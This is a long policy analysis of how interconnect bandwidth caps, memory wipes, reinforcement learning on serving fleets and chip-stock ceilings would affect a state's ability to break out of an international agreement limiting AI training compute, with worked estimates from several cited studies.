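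Copies of a model in training have to exchange gradients after every step, while copies that serve users send and receive little more than text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin derived the 100,000-fold gap mentioned earlier from DeepSeek-R1. At two bytes for each of its 671 billion weights, one set of gradients is 1.34 terabytes, which each group of chips holding a copy both sends and receives at every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic averages 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second. A rack of 72 chips serving the same model handles at most about 10,000 tokens per chip per second, which at two bytes per token is 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin round these rates to 10^11 and 10^6.

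A cap between those numbers leaves text service alone but makes training wait. If chips can compute and send data at the same time, the slowdown is roughly

S = size of one update ÷ (cap × computing time between updates)

whenever the result is more than 1. With a cap of 1 megabyte per second (MB/s), R1's gradients would take over 15 days to leave a rack, while the computation behind them takes 10 seconds. S would be about 134,000, and no useful run would ever finish.

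### From fixed sets to pods

The idea goes back to a 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They proposed the "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to each other but are hard to connect to other chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart then worked out how strict the limit would have to be.

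The example uses pods of 128 H100s, the number that held one copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B during most of its training. That model has 405 billion weights, so each pod had to pass on about 812 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131,000 MB/s in each direction. Serving the model would take about 0.085 MB/s per pod, so training needed about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

A cap just below 131,000 MB/s would be no use, because training methods can reduce how much data chips exchange. Scher and Thiergart assumed that a violator could make its updates 100 times smaller and send them 100 times less often, which would reduce the traffic to 13.1 MB/s. They wanted even training done this way to take about 100 times as long as it would on a normal network, so they suggested a cap of 0.125 MB/s, slightly above what inference needs. A standard Ethernet cable is far faster, carrying at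 least 125 MB/s.

A cap that strict also obstructs legitimate work, since loading Llama 3.1 onto a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that opens a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. They present all these numbers as illustrations, and the factor of 10,000 for better training methods is the least certain. Half of it comes from an experiment in compressing updates while fine-tuning an existing model, and the result may not carry over to training a new one.

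### Training over slow links

The other half comes from DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Every group of chips starts with the same weights and trains on its own data for a set number of steps without exchanging anything with the others. Each group then computes the change in its weights and sends only that. The groups average these changes, apply the result to the weights they started from, and begin another round. With 100 steps per round, they communicate a hundredth as often as in ordinary training.

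The method wastes some computation because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Rahman compares two copies to walkers going down parallel valleys, whose average position may be on the hill between them. In the experiments that Scher and Thiergart reviewed, a model with 150 million weights did about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary training. A model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse than with ordinary training at 125 steps, and worse still at 500.

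Later versions of DiLoCo reduce communication further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the update in parts while training continues. SparseLoCo compresses each update heavily and includes whatever the compression dropped in the next update. Developers used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B, the largest published model of this kind, with 72.7 billion weights and 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training. Rahman reports that they compressed updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and that the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing.

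Covenant-72B matched Meta's Llama 2 70B after training on substantially less text, but this may partly reflect improvements in training data and methods since Llama 2 came out in 2023. A fairer test would compare Covenant-72B with an identical model trained in the ordinary way.

Its published settings still allow a rough estimate for a larger model. The developers exchanged updates every 30 steps. With the same compression, an update for a model with a trillion weights would be about 27 gigabytes. If each step takes 10 seconds, a rack computes for five minutes and then needs 46 minutes to send its update at 10 MB/s. The run would take nine or ten times as long as on a fast network. By the same calculation, S would be about 90 at 1 MB/s and 730 at Scher and Thiergart's 0.125 MB/s, while a cap of 125 MB/s would cause no delay.

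If a developer could wait 500 steps between exchanges, those figures would fall by a factor of 17, and a cap of 10 MB/s would stop mattering. Nobody has shown that this works for a model with a trillion weights or with thousands of copies of a model. Covenant-72B used about 20 copies, whereas a million H100s in pods of 128 would hold nearly 8,000. Averaging that many could waste more computation than the slow links do.

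### What slow links would cost

Rahman's simulator estimates these losses for a developer whose chips sit in groups of at most 16 H100-equivalents and who can train for up to 740 days. It multiplies the raw computation by several efficiency factors to get the equivalent amount of ordinary training.

The first factor covers the interval between exchanges. It equals 1 − α × log10(H), where H is the number of steps per round and α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion weights, so taking 50 steps per round wastes about 9% of the computation. Compressing updates 150-fold wastes another 1%. Drift between copies causes the largest loss in most of the runs, leaving between 15% and 90% of the computation useful. If the model is too big for one group, it has to be split across several groups that pass intermediate results to each other. On conservative assumptions, splitting it into eight parts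 leaves only 56% of the computation useful.

The table gives Rahman's cheapest hardware for a run worth 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training.

| Link speed per group | In MB/s | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 125 | $13 million |
| 300 megabits per second | 37.5 | $19 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 12.5 | $31 million |
| 30 megabits per second | 3.75 | $119 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 1.25 | $2.8 billion |

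With links of 100 megabits per second between groups of chips, the hardware costs about three times as much as in a single cluster. Rahman does not consider that a serious obstacle for a well-funded developer. But making the links ten times slower multiplies the cost by another 90, because the cheapest plan needs more than 3,000 groups instead of 34. At least for groups this small, a cap of tens of megabytes per second would therefore be a nuisance, while a cap near one megabyte per second would be close to prohibitive.

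Larger runs slow down more at the same link speed. For 10^26 FLOP at 100 megabits per second, the cheapest plan costs $3.8 billion and uses about 75,000 H100s. On an intact network, those chips could finish in about 19 days using the 8-bit arithmetic that the simulator assumes. If they need the full 740 days, S is close to 40. The developer would also get a weaker model. Small groups of chips lack the memory for a model of the right size, so they would train a smaller one for too long, and it would be no better than a model from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

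Rahman fitted these factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. The jump in cost at low speeds is probably real, because it follows from the volume of data. The exact costs above 10^26 FLOP are much less certain, as Rahman acknowledges.

### Testing a cap on real chips

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a prototype cap on traffic between servers. They rented two servers with two Nvidia A100s each and measured the traffic between them. Training two small language models averaged 2,000 to 3,000 MB/s, while answering text questions produced about 0.01 MB/s. They chose a cap of 1 MB/s. Among the permitted uses, image generation came closest to the cap, with bursts of about 0.7 MB/s at one request every two seconds. Video generation needed less because each clip took so long to compute.

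A later training run used DiLoCo and exchanged updates every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and it came in occasional bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s instead of a steady stream. The bursts were still far above normal inference traffic, and the monitoring software flagged them.

The 1 MB/s cap is better at flagging a training run than at slowing it. At that rate, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes would take almost four months to cross the link, while DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours. The traffic figures suggest that the ordinary run lasted about an hour and a half, so enforcing the cap would have slowed ordinary training about 2,000-fold but DiLoCo perhaps 20-fold. This version of DiLoCo did not use the heavy compression of Covenant-72B, which could have reduced the slowdown further.

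Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge several weaknesses. They tested four older chips and small models, which is weak evidence about a production cluster. Their monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, which makes that version "trivially spoofable". A cap cannot show which permitted model a company is serving, and it does not prevent training inside a single pod. It may also fail against methods that need little communication, including reinforcement learning and LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of the weights. Loading a model at any practical speed would also exceed the cap. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-weight model they served would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s.

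Capping each server separately would also be impractical for large models, which companies often serve from a dozen servers at once. The pod has to include all of those servers, and a bigger pod can train a bigger model internally.

Engineers are working on restraints that depend less on the operator's honesty. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of one that would complement a cap on link speed. A rack behind a slow link still accumulates training progress in its memory. If inspectors regularly had the operator erase all of it and reload only approved models, the rack would need its latest weights again before it could continue training. Sending back a trillion one-byte weights at 10 MB/s would take 28 hours, so a daily wipe would leave no time to train.

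To prove that it has erased a machine, the operator fills the memory with data computed from a number that the inspector supplies. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations and sets a deadline that only a machine storing the data can meet. Amodo Design estimates from measurements on Nvidia H200s that the process would take 43 minutes for one tray of a newer GB200 system with no disks. With 15 terabytes of disk storage, it could take more than 24 hours, because drives can write much more slowly than advertised. One test drive advertised at 4,000 MB/s averaged about 160 MB/s when the engineers filled it completely.

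A daily wipe would take up 3% of the chips' time if it lasted 43 minutes, which is tolerable, but all of it if it lasted 24 hours, so the disks would have to stay outside the pods. Amodo Design expects to leave less than a gigabyte unwiped. Solid-state drives also keep spare capacity that the host computer cannot normally reach, possibly more than 100 terabytes in a full rack, which is another reason to exclude disks.

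The same company has also built a hardware limiter, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. It uses a data processing unit, a separate processor that handles networking, to cap each tray's traffic.

### Why the estimates disagree

Two further proposals disagree widely about how much a cap would slow training. Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, estimates that links between racks carry about 400,000 MB/s today and that 0.1 MB/s would be enough for text inference. He based the second figure on Google, whose reported traffic works out at only 0.02 MB/s per rack. Yet he thinks a cap alone would hardly slow training. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a cap more than a thousand times looser and predicts that it would make training at least 350 times slower.

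The next table puts the caps on one scale by dividing each by the computing power of the group behind it.

| Estimate | Group of chips | Cap (MB/s) | Cap per H100-equivalent (kB/s) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 0.125 | 1 | about 100 times |
| Clymer | rack of about 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 | 1 | hardly any |
| Covenant-72B settings, scaled up | rack of about 100 H100-equivalents | 10 | 100 | 9–10 times |
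| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200 chips | 125 | 760 | at least 350 times |
| Rahman | up to 16 H100-equivalents | 12.5 | 780 | about 3 times at 10^25 FLOP, 40 at 10^26 |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 1 | 1,600 | perhaps 20 times with DiLoCo |

Lucid Computing and Rahman allow almost the same traffic per unit of computing power. They disagree mainly because they assume models of different sizes. Rahman's developer reaches 10^25 FLOP by training a model with 160 billion weights, which fits in one group. Lucid Computing's violator wants to train a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times as many as the company guesses Anthropic's Fable has. One training copy of that model would fill 16 to 36 racks. DiLoCo reduces traffic between copies, but not between the racks within a copy, which have to exchange intermediate results for every token.

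Lucid Computing's design also includes a router that assigns each incoming request to a random rack, so that one rack cannot reliably reach another. This router causes much of the slowdown. If an operator bypassed it, the slowdown would fall to between 90 and 220 times, or about 25 times with good compression. The company has not built the system yet, and an AI model produced the estimates. The estimates also assume that each rack has about twice the 8-bit speed implied by Rahman's figures for the same hardware. Correcting that would roughly halve the ratio of 350.

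The absolute time is more robust because it depends on the network and hardly at all on the chips' speed. The company calculates that a run of 10^27 FLOP on 10,000 capped racks would take about four years and use $50–100 billion of chip time. Without the cap, the same racks would need about a week. For a model small enough to fit in one rack, though, the Covenant-72B calculation suggests that 125 MB/s would not slow training at all. The proposal acknowledges this and aims only to prevent the training of models larger than those already in service.

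Clymer's cap is as strict as Scher and Thiergart's, but he expects developers to rely on a different kind of training, reinforcement learning, which requires much less communication between chips. He would trust a cap only in combination with another measure, such as wiping memory every few minutes. A wipe that takes 43 minutes is too slow. With such a measure in place, he thinks developers would need at least a year to find new methods, unless AI was already doing the research quickly.

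For a different reason, Rahman calls bandwidth caps likely ineffective at undeclared sites on ordinary internet connections, where no inspector could impose them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider declared data centres, where inspectors could impose a cap. The two conclusions are compatible, and together they mean that a cap on links restricts only the chips that inspectors already know about.

By every estimate that covers ordinary training, a cap would make it unworkable, since it needs at least 100,000 MB/s. The same estimates put the needs of text inference very low. Lucid Computing calculates that a rack reading many images could legitimately take in 30 to 60 MB/s, compared with 5 or 6 MB/s for text with generous overheads. A cap high enough for images would barely slow a DiLoCo run on a model that fits in one rack, so a strong cap would probably require negotiators to restrict image services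 on the same racks.

Even a moderate S would be valuable against covert diversion. Half of China's running chips could finish 10^27 FLOP in about two to four weeks on good networks. An S of 10 would stretch that to five to nine months, and an S of 100 to four to eight years. But half of the American fleet would need only 20 days at an S of 10. A secret run would take longer than this in both countries because it would have to use less than half the fleet. Inspectors would notice if half the chips stopped serving customers.

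### When the violator restores the links

In an open breakout, the violator can choose between training under the cap and restoring the network first. If D is the length of the run on an intact network and R is the time needed to restore the links, then

breakout time = conversion time + the shorter of (S × D) and (R + D)

Restoring the network is faster than training over the capped links whenever the slowdown from the cap, S, is greater than 1 + R ÷ D. A run of 10^27 FLOP on a million H100-equivalents would take 29 days at full link speed (D). If the violator can restore the links in 60 days (R), any S above about 3 gives the same breakout time of 89 days plus conversion time. Tightening the cap from 10 MB/s to 0.1 MB/s would therefore greatly hinder a secret run but would not delay an open one.

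Scher and Thiergart like interconnect limits partly because engineers can easily change them if a treaty's terms change, but they concede that this also makes it "very easy to break such a treaty agreement". They give the American withdrawal from the Iran deal as an example.

R depends on how the agreement limits the network. A software cap is only a setting. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install one in a couple of person-weeks, and removing it should take hours.

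Reconnecting unplugged cables takes longer. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each with one cable to the wider network. At five minutes per cable, reconnecting them would take about 8,300 hours of work, or five days for 200 technicians on eight-hour shifts. Engineers would then have to test the network, which would take an unprepared party one to three weeks and a prepared one a few days, according to the estimates in the previous section.

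If inspectors had removed the switches, the violator would first need new ones. A standard three-layer network of 64-port switches can connect at most 65,536 chips at full speed, using 5,120 switches, so a site with 100,000 chips would need thousands. Nobody seems to have published how long it takes to replace a network of that size. But the violator would already have the building, electricity, cooling and chips, so the time needed to build an entire data centre gives an upper bound for a capable party with the equipment ready. Nvidia reported in 2024 that xAI had built the original Colossus site, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days, and had started training 19 days after the first rack arrived.

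The table combines these figures into rough estimates for one site with 100,000 chips.

| Restraint | What the violator has to do | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Software cap | Change settings and restart | Hours |
| Hardware limiters, original network still in place | Reconnect around the limiters and test | 1–3 weeks |
| Unplugged cables, left on site | Reconnect and test | 1–4 weeks |
| Removed switches, replacements ready | Install, configure and test | 3 weeks to 4 months |
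| Removed switches, no replacements | Make, buy or seize new ones first | No firm upper bound |

Work can happen at several sites at once if there are enough technicians, so R need not grow with the size of the fleet. The work can also overlap with the rest of the conversion, including loading software and copying data. Adding the full R to the conversion times given earlier would count some of the testing twice.

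Removing the switches is the only restraint here that might add months to a breakout, and it works only if the violator has no replacements. All data centres use network switches, so a state could hold spares for innocent reasons or take them from sites that the agreement does not cover. Storing Iran's centrifuges had the same weakness, because they stayed in the country. An agreement that relied on removing switches would have to require that they be counted as carefully as chips and that any surplus be sent abroad or destroyed. Even then, a country that makes its own switches could eventually replace them.

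Limits built into the chips would be harder to reverse, because the violator would have to replace the chips. But developers can easily train models despite moderate limits of this kind, as DeepSeek showed by training V3 on H800s.

A state could also avoid restoring every link by rebuilding the fast network only inside its ten biggest sites and using low-communication training between them. DiLoCo, one such method, works best with a few large groups, because there are fewer copies to drift apart and each group can hold a large model. With the settings of Covenant-72B, a model with a trillion weights would need about 90 MB/s between sites, less than an ordinary one-gigabit connection carries. The long-distance links would then add almost nothing to the breakout time, and S for a run across several sites could stay close to 1.

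## Does reinforcement learning remove the need to convert?

Converting a fleet and restoring its links take time because pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, needs thousands of chips to work in step. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a fixed collection of text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Generating these attempts is ordinary inference, so a fleet that serves users can do most of the computation for RL with almost no changes. The violator still needs a smaller cluster that can train and a good model to start from.

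### How a model learns from its own attempts

Each round of RL consists of writing, scoring and learning, according to *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025). *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run by the company Prime Intellect on a model with 32 billion weights. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers, called rollouts, to each of 256 problems in mathematics and programming. A program checked the mathematics and ran the code against tests. A training cluster then adjusted the weights eight times and sent out the new version for the next round.

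The training cluster learns from how each rollout compares with the others on the same problem. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, describe the usual method, which gives each rollout an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

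### Most of the machine time goes to inference

Pre-training reuses a fixed text dataset, but in RL the model changes with every update, so it has to keep generating new rollouts, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating rollouts can take 70% of the computing resources when answers can be up to 16,000 tokens long.

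The best accounts come from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that rollouts used 87% of the energy in the last stages of training its 32-billion-weight reasoning model. The rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens and took about eight times as long as the learning steps, so the training chips were idle about three-quarters of the time. Morrison and colleagues call the rollout system "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment".

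These shares would be different if measured in FLOP. Training on a token takes three times as many operations as generating it, so a developer that trained on every rollout would spend only a quarter of its operations on generation. Generation still takes longer because it depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5–20% of their peak speed in RL, compared with 15–35% in pre-training.

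Jaghouar and colleagues report a 4.5-to-1 ratio of inference to training compute. If that ratio counted completed operations, the model would have generated 13 or 14 tokens for every token it was trained on. The ratio more likely compares the capacity of the machines used for each.

### What the serving fleet has to change

Inference servers need very little conversion to generate rollouts, the answers that reinforcement learning trains on. The servers keep the same model in memory and can keep the same software. INTELLECT-2 generated its rollouts with vLLM, a standard program for serving models. The operator feeds the servers problems from a queue, instead of customers' requests or in the gaps between them. If a server breaks, the run loses some answers but continues, and different chips can work at different speeds. A prepared operator could probably start within hours.

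Requiring companies to use inference chips would not slow this part of the work either. A rollout on a mathematics problem consists almost entirely of generating text, which the H20 does well. China's roughly 1 million H20s are weak at training but can do as much inference as about 1.2 million H100s. IFP warned in 2025 that chips like these had become critical to developing frontier models.

### Rollouts from distant sites

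Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 on a cluster in one place, using rollouts that volunteers' machines generated and sent over the internet. Sending 62 gigabytes of new weights to all of these machines took 14 minutes on average. The training cluster needed about 22 minutes per round, and the volunteers' machines kept generating rollouts with slightly old weights while the new ones arrived, so the slow connections added almost no time.

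Two weeks of experiments produced modest gains. The starting model's score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming benchmark, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 for following instructions. That model, QwQ-32B, had already been through extensive RL, which Jaghouar and colleagues think left less to gain. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much a violator could achieve, though INTELLECT-2 is still good evidence that distance is no obstacle.

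Its successor had 106 billion weights, and Sacra reports that Prime Intellect trained it with RL on 512 H200s. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* says the model outperformed many larger ones. The run shows how few chips useful RL can need, but not whether those chips can be far apart.

Sending the weights has since become easier. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of a model's weights don't change from one RL update to the next at the 16-bit precision that servers use, because most changes are too small to survive rounding. By sending only the weights that changed, they cut the transfer for a model with 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the servers ended up with exactly the same weights as they would after a full transfer. They tested no model larger than that, but the explanation depends on rounding and on the small steps typical of RL, so it should apply to bigger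 models too.

They also showed that several training clusters can share the learning. Their method matched DiLoCo's results on four small models and, in the largest test, used less than a seventeenth of the traffic.

### A fleet and a small training cluster

Suppose a company serves a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on 100,000 H100s at several sites. It uses another 10,000 H100s with fast links for permitted fine-tuning. It then assigns half the serving fleet to rollouts.

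At 25% utilisation, the training cluster performs about 2.5 × 10^18 operations per second. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token, so training on one token takes 2.2 × 10^11 operations, and the cluster can train on 11 million tokens per second, or about 1,100 rollouts of 10,000 tokens. To supply the cluster, each of the 50,000 serving chips has to generate 220 tokens per second if every rollout is used, or 1,100 if four out of five are discarded. An H100 can easily generate 220 tokens per second, and 1,100 is plausible for a well-run fleet.

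Writing and learning together total 3 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP a day. DeepSeek used roughly 10^24 FLOP to train R1 from V3, an amount this company could match in two to four days.

Conversion takes up hardly any of that time, because the training cluster already runs RL code and the servers already run the model. If an agreement allowed post-training up to 10^23 FLOP, the company would reach the limit in four to eight hours and could break the agreement by letting a permitted run continue.

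After that, the speed of the run depends on the size of the training cluster. At the same rates, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take six months to a year. Finishing it in a month would require 60,000 to 120,000 training chips, and a company that had to convert them from serving would face the same tests, failures and network problems as in pre-training. RL therefore removes most of the conversion time for a small run, but for a very large one it only reduces the number of chips to convert.

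More chips cannot shorten every part of the work. *SortedRL* puts the time to generate one round of rollouts at 15 to 20 minutes for a leading model with 32 billion weights. A thousand rounds run one after another would take 10 to 14 days on a fleet of any size. Developers save time by overlapping the rounds. *ReFlow* (2026) describes systems that generate rollouts and train the model in parallel on separate machines, so some rollouts come from an older version of the model. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a recommended limit of eight updates on how old that version can be. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes ECHO-2, which uses this limit, the speed of the machines and the delay in sending weights to calculate how many servers a training cluster needs.

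That delay matters more for a bigger model. V3's weights take up 1.34 terabytes at 16-bit precision and would take three hours to send to a site over a one-gigabit connection. If only 1% of the weights changed, sending those would take less than two minutes, or 22 minutes even with a 10 MB/s cap on each rack.

The violator also needs suitable tasks, reliable scoring and settings that keep training stable. Prime Intellect saw the model collapse in all of its smaller trial runs. For Olmo 3, more than 90% of the chip time spent on RL went into experiments and failed attempts rather than the final runs. A violator could lose weeks if it started this work on the day of the breakout, but it could save much of that time by doing the work beforehand in small permitted runs.

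### How far RL can go without new pre-training

Developers have greatly increased their use of RL since 2024. It still accounted for a small part of the compute used to train Olmo 3, whose final reasoning stages took 97,000 chip-hours, compared with 1.12 million for the model they started from. Some companies devote a much larger share of their compute to RL. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, spent more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the underlying model. This is one company's disclosure, and no comparable figures cover the whole industry.

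Post-training, including RL, seems to be using more compute. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, credit the major gains of the preceding months to more compute for RL. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares the resources that frontier post-training now needs with those that pre-training needed at the start of 2023.

OpenAI's models give the best evidence of what RL can achieve. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any RL. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Much of the difference came from RL. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its capability index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024. It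 links the change to RL and reasoning models, but the link is loose because OpenAI did not present its first reasoning model, o1, until September 2024.

Large gains may not need an enormous training run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took far less. That is well below the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that extrapolating from GPT-5 suggests, so a violator might not need 10^27 FLOP to surpass the permitted models.

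Pre-training still matters. The same article describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November with much lower pre-training loss than its predecessors and a large jump in overall capability. A violator limited to RL would give up improvements from pre-training.

It would also depend on the model it started with. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 16 rollouts have less than a 2% chance of including a success, and without one the model learns nothing from that problem. A big fleet can partly compensate by running 1,000 rollouts, which raises the chance to 63%. But no realistic fleet could run enough rollouts to train a model that succeeds once in a trillion attempts.

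The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* is sceptical that RL can replace pre-training. In pre-training, a model gets a correction on every token, whereas an RL rollout of 10,000 tokens may only be marked right or wrong once, at the end. RL also works best where a program can check the answer, so its gains may be narrower. But much of AI research consists of programming and experiments with measurable results, so narrow gains could be enough for the automated AI research that negotiators fear. They are less likely to be enough for biology, where checking an answer may require a laboratory.

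A breakout in late 2026 would probably not produce a jump as large as the one from GPT-4o to o3. GPT-4o had undergone little RL of this kind, while the permitted models would already have had a great deal. Jaghouar and colleagues found QwQ-32B, which had already undergone RL, harder to train stably than a similar model that had not, and they suspect that each further round of RL makes training less stable. RL could still push a model over a dangerous threshold if the model was already close.

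### Counting RL

RL changes a model's weights, so the draft by Scher and colleagues would treat it as training. The total depends on which operations inspectors include. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) provides a simple basis:

total FLOP = rollouts + updates + scoring by other models

If the company in the example discards four out of five rollouts, updates make up 38% of its operations. A rule that counted only updates would let the company perform 2.7 times as many operations under the same limit. Discarded rollouts should count too, because the company had to generate them to find the useful ones.

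Even a complete FLOP count treats RL leniently, because a developer running at 10% utilisation can use two and a half times as many chip-hours as one running at 25% before reaching the same total. Counting chip-hours weighted by each chip's rated speed would avoid this. More fundamentally, the same number of FLOP produces different amounts of ability in different kinds of training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* suggests that extra compute probably brings larger gains in reasoning training, which is a good argument for a separate, lower limit on post-training.

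In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a limit on pre-training loss, alongside other measurements. Such a limit would not capture RL at all. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, acknowledges that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica explains that Anthropic expects such a limit to encourage labs to get more out of RL instead.

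Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their compute, which could provide a declared figure for rollout compute under an agreement. Inspectors would struggle to confirm that figure, because generating rollouts and serving customers look much the same from outside.

### Writing the training data in advance

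A fleet can also generate text to train another model. Olmo 3 used such synthetic data in several stages of training. Generating it took 4.9 million AMD chip-hours, compared with 1.5 million H100-hours for all the final training runs. The AMD chips were less powerful, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the effort was clearly large. This work can easily be spread across distant machines. In July 2025, Prime Intellect released four million reasoning examples that contributors had generated together.

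At 1,000 tokens per second each, the 50,000 serving chips in the example could generate 60 trillion tokens in two weeks, as much text as a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP would use. It is doubtful that so much synthetic text would be good enough, but a smaller amount could fill gaps in a party's data. The party could generate the text before a breakout, while appearing to serve customers.

Training a model on text written by a stronger model is called distillation. This helps a party that is behind, but copying answers does not by itself take the leader past its own best model. A developer can do better by having the model attempt each problem many times and keeping only the correct answers, which make better training text than the model's usual output.

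Developers normally discard rollouts once an RL run has used them. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) reports that saved rollouts can preserve what the model learned. A government that had promised to delete a dangerous model could therefore destroy every copy of the weights and still keep much of the model's ability in ordinary text files.

Training on model-written data is prohibited if the run exceeds the limit, but writing the data is not, because it changes no weights. Negotiators could add the FLOP spent on writing to the total for any model that learns from the text, but this would add little to the total for large runs. Writing 60 trillion tokens with a model of V3's size takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half a percent of a 10^27 FLOP run. The rule would matter more for distillation into small models. If a model of V3's size writes the text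 and a model with 4 billion weights learns from it, writing each token takes about three times as many operations as learning from it.

### Spending more on each task

A party can also get more from a permitted model without training it, by letting it reason for longer or by having many copies attempt the same problem and choosing the best result. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* attributes most of the recent progress to the compute a model uses on each answer rather than the compute used for RL. On that view, RL is valuable largely because it teaches models to make good use of longer reasoning, and the permitted models have already learned to do this.

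How much further the gains go depends on the model. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that improve only up to the amount of compute per task they used in training from newer ones that keep improving far beyond it. The newer models make a large fleet more dangerous, because a government could give one problem thousands of times the compute that any customer would pay for. Tillman also warns that they make testing for dangerous abilities much harder, since a model could appear safe at an ordinary level of compute but show dangerous abilities at the level a whole fleet could supply.

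One weakness of extra inference as a substitute for training is that it has to be repeated on every task, whereas a trained model keeps its new ability and its owner can copy it. This matters little if the task is a single research breakthrough or a design for a better training method. The owner can also make the gain permanent by training a model on the results, but the limits on training then apply.

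Running a fixed model with more compute per task requires no conversion time, and a ban on training would not prohibit it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concentrates on pre-training but accepts that agreements may later have to cover inference. A user could easily evade a cap on FLOP per task by dividing one task into many. Regulators could instead approve models only after testing them with as much compute per task as a party's whole fleet could provide, but they would have to repeat the tests as fleets grew. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing power grew 2.6-fold. If both rates continued for two years, agent capacity would grow 21-fold and computing power about sevenfold, so a ceiling based on H100-equivalents could miss much of the growth in what a fleet can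 do with a fixed model.

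## How low would a ceiling on chips have to be?

Counting H100-equivalents is a crude way to measure what a fleet can do with a permitted model. It works much better for a prohibited run, whose length depends directly on the number of chips. Solving the computing-time formula for N gives the largest stock that would still need time T to finish a run of C FLOP:

N = S × C ÷ (T × P × u)

At 40% utilisation on an intact network, one H100-equivalent performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The one-year ceiling is the size of the prohibited run divided by that number. The last column compares the ceiling with the roughly 29 million H100-equivalents running in the United States.

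| Prohibited run (FLOP) | Ceiling for 1 month | Ceiling for 3 months | Ceiling for 1 year | One-year ceiling as share of US fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 960 | 320 | 80 | 0.0003% |
| 10^25 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 800 | 0.003% |
| 10^26 | 96,000 | 32,000 | 8,000 | 0.03% |
| 10^27 | 960,000 | 320,000 | 80,000 | 0.3% |
| 10^28 | 9.6 million | 3.2 million | 800,000 | 3% |

To keep a 10^24 FLOP training run a year away, a country could have only ten ordinary eight-chip servers. Governments are unlikely to accept that limit to delay a model that would probably be weaker than ones anyone can already download. For a 10^27 FLOP run, the United States would have to take 99.7% of its running chips out of use, and China 96–98%.

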